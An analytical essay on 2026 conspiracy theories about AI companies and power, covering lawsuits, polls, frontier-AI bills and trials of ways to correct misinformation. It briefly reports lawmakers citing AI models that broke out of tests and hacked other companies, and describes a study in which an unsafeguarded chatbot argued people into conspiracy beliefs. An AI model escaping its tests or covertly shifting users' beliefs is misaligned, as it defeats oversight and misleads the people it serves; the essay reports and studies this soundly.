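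Dow warned in November 2026 that the debate was acquiring the features that had distorted public discussion of Covid-19, and that the time to act was before conspiracy theories became entrenched. He thinks AI attracts them because people want to make sense of uncertainty, feel in control and belong, and AI affects all three. Experts disagree about what AI will do next, so the uncertainty won't go away soon. Dow's warning applies to both sides of the debate, since he also cites posts in which Trump treated a policy disagreement as part of a hidden effort to help China.

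### Disputes with a factual core

On September 18, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. This is a conspiracy allegation in the legal sense, since American antitrust law forbids any "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The leaders' statements are public, but rivals can say similar things without agreeing on anything. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. Amodei's request could mean he wanted to stay within the law, or that he knew cooperation might break it.

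The suit also shows that a measure to make AI safer can look like a concentration of power. A slowdown agreed by four companies might reduce the risks from AI, but those companies would also be deciding together what everyone else could buy. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

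On October 9 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders would need the internal messages to judge why the company dismissed them.

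The case matters even if OpenAI was right, because people's willingness to reveal a secret depends partly on what happens to those who do. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other employees felt the same, their silence should reassure outsiders less.

The clearest dispute over government surveillance began in February, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, which would still have allowed the analysis of purchased records that worried Amodei. Critics could point to this gap in the law without alleging that the department had a secret plan to exploit it, and nothing in the public argument established that it had one. The Pentagon then tried to label Anthropic a security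 risk, and the dispute reached a federal appeals court. In September Trump said that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

Anthropic was the company accused in November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some of its employees had come to think humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were anonymous, but she also cited public remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She also quoted a slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

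Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said he opposed letting AI govern, which he distinguished from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

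His distinction is reasonable and covers the remark about life-critical cases fairly well. But the phrase about free will was easy to deny because it was far broader than anything Mills had quoted him as saying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. His denial couldn't settle what some of his employees believe, which readers can't check either. Everyone involved also had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, its shares fell below their initial price that day, and the executives who spoke up for human control run its competitors.

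At least one person has turned to violence. In April 2026, Altman's home in San Francisco was firebombed, an attack that PauseAI condemned. The suspect reportedly feared that AI would wipe out humanity, not that a cabal was using it to seize power. One attack can't show how often frightening claims lead to violence, or whether this man would have attacked somebody without them. But it gave opponents a reason to link peaceful campaigners to a crime.

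### What the polls measure

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that Americans' views of AI were more negative than positive in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Roser warns that many people will take a middle answer if a survey offers one.

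Pew had also found in August 2023 that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited. The latest figure probably comes from the survey behind *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), which Pew published in August, before Coxon resigned. By this measure, three years of accusations, extinction warnings and rapid progress hardly changed overall concern, though it rose among young adults, who worry that AI will take jobs.

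In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the same poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. YouGov asked about AI's risks that month, just after Trump's posts, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious. The posts might have widened that partisan gap, but a single poll can't show how much of it was already there.

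The best sign that an alarm had any effect is a rise in public attention to AI. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Coxon's warning was extreme, but he didn't allege a secret plot to seize power, so the rise isn't evidence that conspiracy theories attract attention to AI. These results don't measure how many people believe in a plot, and "human control" could mean control by voters, a president or a company.

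### The bills before Congress

Lawmakers were already writing bills before the September alarm. On July 23, after the Hugging Face hack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Other members proposed the FRONTIER Act the same day, with independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

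By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe how the bills differ.

| Bill | Main requirement | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
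| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Relies on independent organisations for the testing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The sponsors give reasons that others can check. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Jacobs, 2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs points to models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies, and Don Beyer adds the growing number of expert warnings. Senator Adam Schiff cites both in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A letter to the Senate from consumer, civic and AI safety groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), relies on the summer's incidents and on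 whistleblowers. None of them alleges a secret plan to seize power. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but these are evidently the ones they expected to persuade people.

The bills also cover only some of the worries about power. Their main purpose is to stop dangerous models, not to limit monopolies or the government's purchases of personal data. A regulator that can block a company's model would limit the company's power but add to the power of whoever controls the Commerce Department. Karpf, who favors strong regulation in principle, raises this problem when he asks "Which government?" and says he wouldn't trust the present one with the job.

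### Why alarm need not be the cause

In 2026, accusations and extinction warnings multiplied, attention to AI jumped, and stronger bills followed. This sequence does not establish that alarm works, because the Hugging Face hack could account for much of it by itself. The hack frightened researchers, gave reporters a story and gave legislators an example, so alarm and legislation could have grown together even if neither affected the other.

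The order of events also counts against that conclusion. Two of the bills came in July, before Coxon's resignation and the accusations that followed it. Much of the conspiratorial talk seems to have been a reaction to calls for regulation. Trump was answering executives who wanted more oversight, and the attacks Johnston counted increased after Coxon and Amodei spoke.

Stronger bills arrived after September, and the extinction warnings may well have helped, since Beyer and Schiff both mention them. Those warnings came from named people, some of whom gave up well-paid jobs, so their effect wouldn't show that the plot stories helped. A journalist who groups Coxon, Trump and the believers in a basic-income plot together as "AI alarm" could easily credit Trump and the believers with something Coxon did.

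Rising support also does not show that the plot stories did no harm. Suppose the hack raised support for oversight by 12 percentage points and the plot stories lowered it by 4. Polls would show a rise of 8 points, as they would if the hack had added 5 points and the stories another 3. These numbers are invented, but real polls also show only the combined change. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, argues that AI's dangers are real but that doomerism may be counterproductive, and the polls and bills cannot rule that out.

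Hoes and Gilardi avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning the headlines people saw. Nobody can randomly assign a president's posts, but pollsters could ask the same people every month whether they had heard a particular plot story, whether they believed it, and whether they supported specific limits on companies and agencies. If support fell among people who had just heard the story but held steady among similar people who hadn't, that would be fair evidence of harm. The pollsters would need to start before the next story spreads.

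## Tested ways to warn the public without feeding misinformation

Researchers have tested many ways to talk people out of conspiracy theories or protect them in advance. In most trials, a method succeeds if it reduces belief in false theories. That is a poor measure for anyone who wants the public to take real abuses of AI seriously, because a method that makes people doubt everything would also succeed.

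### Why disbelief is the wrong measure

Discernment is the ability to believe true claims more than false ones. Researchers usually measure it by subtracting average belief in false claims from average belief in true ones. For example, people might rate their belief in several alleged plots, some of them real, from 0 to 100.

| | Belief in real plots | Belief in false plots | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
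| Before | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After method A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| After method B | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| After method C | 45 | 30 | 15 |

All three methods lower belief in false plots by 10 points, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only that belief. But method B just makes people more doubtful in general, and method C makes them worse at telling real plots from false ones.

It also matters how many of the claims people see are true. A reader who used to believe everything and now rejects 10 percent of false claims and 3 percent of true ones has improved her discernment. But if she read a newspaper with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, she would avoid one error and make almost three new ones. On a website with 10 true claims and 90 false ones, she would avoid nine errors and make hardly any new ones.

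### Corrections that also cast doubt on the truth

Some common ways of fighting misinformation make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All participants except a control group saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts were fact-checks, tips for spotting fake or biased news, or news reports about misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two made-up ones on a four-point scale.

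In the United States, fact-checks lowered ratings of the false statements by about 0.36 points, and most of the other methods lowered them by 0.14 to 0.27. Four of the six kinds of post also lowered ratings of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks improved discernment. In Poland, no method improved discernment, and news reports worsened it when they didn't explain how rare misinformation is. In Hong Kong, no method had a significant effect.

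In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in false information, although Hoes and colleagues write in their summary that every method did. The harm was small and may not last. When they questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had gone.

In a campaign about AI, fact-checking a particular claim gives people a reason to reject that claim, while a general alarm about the spread of misinformation may lead them to doubt whatever they read next. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review of work on health misinformation, cites research suggesting that such efforts can do more harm than good among people who haven't met any misinformation. Warning the whole country about an AI conspiracy theory that few people have heard of could therefore be a mistake.

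Repeating a false claim to correct it seems less risky than people often fear. *Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* reports a trial in Sierra Leone that tested whether dramas about typhoid led listeners who had started with correct beliefs to adopt false ones. One version made those listeners less likely than the control group to believe the false claims, and the other made no clear difference.

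O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, the broadest summary of research on changing conspiracy beliefs. They found that fewer than half of the methods changed these beliefs, usually by a small amount. Arguing with people who had already heard a theory lowered belief by at most 0.37 standard deviations. Refuting a theory before people heard it worked better, with effects of up to 1.3 standard deviations. A three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience had an effect of 1.07 standard deviations, whereas an ordinary research methods course had no significant effect.

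The two largest effects of early refutation came from a single paper, and few of the studies checked whether any effect lasted. O'Mahony and colleagues list one case in which early refutation slightly raised belief, although they write that it always worked. A larger problem is that they ranked the methods by how far conspiracy belief fell, which can't show which methods left people able to recognise a real conspiracy.

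In one of the papers they reviewed, *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) tested three approaches on 813 Hungarians. Rational arguments and ridicule of believers both reduced conspiracy beliefs, but appeals to sympathy for the people accused did not. The evidence for ridicule is weaker, because its advantage over the control group narrowly missed statistical significance in the review's figures. Plain argument works at least as well, so a campaign that hopes to win believers over has little reason to insult them.

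### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Psychologists also call it inoculation, because people get a weakened version of a misleading argument together with the reasons it is wrong. The best-known example is Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by producing it. *Good News about Bad News* reports a randomised trial in which the game lowered players' reliability ratings of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations. The test headlines did not appear in the game, so players hadn't just memorised the answers.

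But a player who had learned to doubt every headline could get the same score. Researchers use signal detection theory to estimate separately how well people tell true items from false ones and how readily they call anything false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier trials with this method and found that players usually became more likely to call headlines false but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

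One Indian study was an exception, because its players did improve. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a preregistered attempt to repeat that study. The researchers varied which headlines people saw before the game and which they saw after, and found no significant change in ability or doubt. Among participants who saw the headlines in the earlier study's order, there was a weak sign of more doubt but no improvement in ability.

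The choice of headlines can also make a benefit appear where there is none. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* gives the example of a test that uses believable false headlines and doubtful-sounding true ones. A general rise in suspicion could then look like better judgement, because belief in the false headlines has further to fall.

Supporters of prebunking can reasonably reply that inoculation improves discernment overall, according to a recent meta-analysis cited in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. The statement adds that the extra suspicion may come partly from how researchers design their tests, for instance when they include more false items than true ones. In the trial reported in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one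 kind of inoculation made people slightly better at spotting false arguments for delaying climate action and left their judgement of true statements on both sides about the same.

The evidence seems good enough to justify prebunking a specific false claim or trick. It is much weaker for a game or advert that mainly teaches people that somebody is trying to fool them. In the AI debate, a prebunk that told people to distrust any talk of secret plans would also make them distrust a sound warning about secret loyalties in military AI. It would be safer to teach people to ask what evidence the speaker offers and who else could check it, though this would need its own trial.

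People who spread conspiracy theories can prepare an audience to resist prebunking. O'Mahony and colleagues describe an experiment in which prebunking helped less when researchers told people beforehand that someone would try to inoculate them. A speaker who says "they will tell you this is a conspiracy theory" is giving much the same warning.

Another approach is to warn people about whoever is spreading the stories. *Fighting fire with fire* examines prebunking framed around a plausible conspiracy, and describes the record of such interventions in general as "modest and mixed". A campaign that tried this with AI would need evidence of a real influence operation, because otherwise it would be spreading an unsupported conspiracy theory of its own.

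### Arguing with an AI

The best evidence of lasting change comes from conversations with AI systems. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three exchanges over about eight minutes, replying to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

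On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27 percent of those who had argued with the AI ended below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief hadn't recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

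The researchers instructed the AI to argue against whatever theory a participant named, even if it was true. In the second study, they therefore had GPT-4 Turbo rate how plausible each theory was and compared the effects across the plausibility groups. The most plausible group contained only real conspiracies, including ECHELON.

| Plausibility of the theory | Share of participants | Change in belief compared with the control group | 95 percent confidence interval |
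|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of five levels | 1.2% | +6.5 points | −39 to +52 |
| Second highest | 5.9% | −5.5 points | −14 to +4 |
| Lowest | 30.3% | −16.3 points | −21 to −11 |

This is the right pattern, since belief fell most for the wildest theories and didn't fall for the true ones. But the figure for true conspiracies comes from only about 20 people, and its confidence interval runs from a large fall to an even larger rise. Participants in the first study also rated 15 false theories and three true ones, including one about the tobacco industry. Their discernment between true and false theories improved by 1.5 points more than the control group's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

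The same AI model also both argued and rated plausibility. It could identify ECHELON as real because governments and journalists had written about it for years. It would probably have rated a true conspiracy that was still secret as implausible. In 2012, a model trained on official denials might well have talked people out of their true belief in the NSA's phone database.

Later trials tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* (2025) varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and most of the changes made little difference. According to a summary by ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, the conversations work mainly because of the facts in the AI's replies.

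It is less clear whether the messenger matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar test on Covid-19 theories. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was a person. Participants saw the supposed person as more neutral, which seemed to explain the difference.

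Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, or that the messenger matters more when the subject is health. If perceived neutrality is what matters, an AI company's chatbot would be a poor choice for answering suspicions about AI companies, and an independent person with the same facts might do better.

Many allegations about AI companies concern unfolding events about which few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking with an AI lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with a chat on another subject, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the attack on Trump, when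 almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

These results show that people can become less sure of a plot even when nobody can yet disprove it. They can't show that people became more accurate, because investigators didn't have the full story either. Reassuringly, the AI didn't increase people's trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump. "Nobody knows yet" is a fair answer to an early allegation against an AI company, as long as the speaker doesn't treat it as clearing the company.

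An AI can also argue for a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. After a later correction, people who had heard the case for the theory believed it less than they had at the start.

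When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to refute them hardly changed. The AI could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Campaigners who check every sentence in a warning can likewise mislead people if the sentences together imply something false.

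The same study also gives some support to worries about AI and power. Whoever sets a popular system's instructions can shift many people's beliefs in either direction, and those people may not notice. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that refuted them.

### RAND's reassuring story

Douglas Yeung, who wrote RAND's 2023 commentary on AI conspiracy theories, wanted officials and researchers to answer such theories before they took hold. Some of his advice fits the later trials. He recommended warning people at the moment they meet misinformation. He also recommended explaining how organisations use particular AI tools, such as facial recognition in stadiums, and what data they collect and why. These explanations give people facts they can check. He added that developers should first try to make sure their tools don't cause undue harm.

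He also wanted campaigns to emphasise scientific agreement. That can work for vaccines and autism, where researchers agree, but experts disagree about whether AI will concentrate power. Critics could easily expose a campaign that invented a consensus.

His idea of replacing the story about private control is worse. Suppose the public's average belief that a few private companies control the leading AI systems is 70 out of 100, and that its average belief that those companies are secretly plotting to abolish elections is 30. A campaign that lowers both by 10 points corrects people about the plot but misleads them about who controls AI, while discernment, the gap between the two averages, stays at 40.

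Yeung's replacement story describes wider access to information and doesn't deny outright that AI is privately controlled. Each sentence of it could be true, but access is different from control. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day has no say in how the company trains it or when it is withdrawn. Someone who heard only about access would probably get a false idea of who is in charge, much as the listeners did when an AI used true facts to mislead them. Yeung's suggestion that campaigns present algorithms as "a mere reflection of ourselves" has the same problem, since companies decide what those algorithms promote.

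An official could truthfully say that companies have released some capable models that anyone can download and run, and that they can't take those copies back. This limits the companies' control somewhat, though they still decide which models to release.

An honest message would start with the fact that makes people suspicious, which is that a few private companies control the leading AI systems. It could say that this is public knowledge and that nobody has produced evidence of a joint plot to seize power, then explain which laws limit the companies and where those laws fall short. The vaccine trials suggest that such openness would reduce trust less than vague reassurance would. It would also leave people free to worry about the control these companies do have.

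### Rewriting one warning

The same approach can turn a conspiratorial claim into a warning that people can check. Imagine this post about an invented company, Halden AI:

> Halden AI is secretly building a machine to spy on every American. Its bosses have already handed the government the keys, and the media are in on it.

Suppose the person who wrote it has seen a real contract between Halden and a federal agency, and has guessed the rest. A better version would be:

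> In March, Halden signed a contract that lets a federal agency use its AI to analyse phone-location records from data brokers. Nothing in the contract bars searches for Americans, and two competitors have similar contracts. The agency could trace where most people with a phone have been without a warrant, but there is no evidence that it has done this. Nobody outside Halden and the agency knows what they intend. Halden says the system is for finding smugglers, which may be true. We are almost certain about the contract, because the agency published it. We think there is about a 30 percent chance that, by the end of next year, the agency will search for Americans who aren't suspects, because it did so with an earlier system. Our warning is wrong if another binding rule bars these searches or if the system can't carry them out. If the agency's inspector general confirms either, we will say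 so at the top of this page.

The rewrite keeps the fact that alarmed the writer and drops the unsupported claim about the media. Separating actions from intentions also makes the warning harder to dismiss. Halden could truthfully deny that it plans to spy on everyone, just as General Alexander could deny keeping dossiers, but that wouldn't answer the point about the contract. If an internal memo later revealed a plan, the writer could add it as evidence of intent.

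The last part is needed because a 30 percent forecast isn't proved wrong if the deadline passes without such searches. But a rule against the searches would show that the writer had misunderstood the agency's powers.

Only some of these steps have support from trials, and none of the trials tested a warning about AI and power.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Give specific facts | Trials of AI conversations, which tested corrections rather than warnings |
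| Drop the unsupported plot | Experiments in which speakers lost trust for alleging one |
| State a probability | Trials with road salting and a game of risk |
| Admit facts that favour the company | Partial support from vaccine trials in which admitting drawbacks raised trust |
| Add context, such as the competitors' contracts | A trial shows that true facts can mislead without context, but doesn't test this remedy |
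| Separate what the company did, what it makes possible and what it intends | Sensible practice only |
| Say what would prove the warning wrong | Sensible practice only |

The rewrite also doesn't call the original post a conspiracy theory, because Prims found that people can accept that label and still believe the claim.

There is some evidence that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, which partly answers a campaigner who might object that nobody will share the duller version. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a theory before and after talking to an AI. Most of the AI models could raise belief in the theory, but this made people only slightly more willing to post in its favour. When the AI argued against the theory, what people were willing to post changed much more. The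 posts were never published and the participants weren't activists, so a campaign shouldn't rely too heavily on this result.

It would be better to test the two versions directly. Researchers could show people the original post, the rewrite or neither, and ask them to rate the likelihood of several true and false claims about AI companies. They should ask again at least a week later, since the effects Hoes and colleagues found in the United States had disappeared by then. The rewrite would be worth using if it raised belief in the true claims without raising belief in the false ones.
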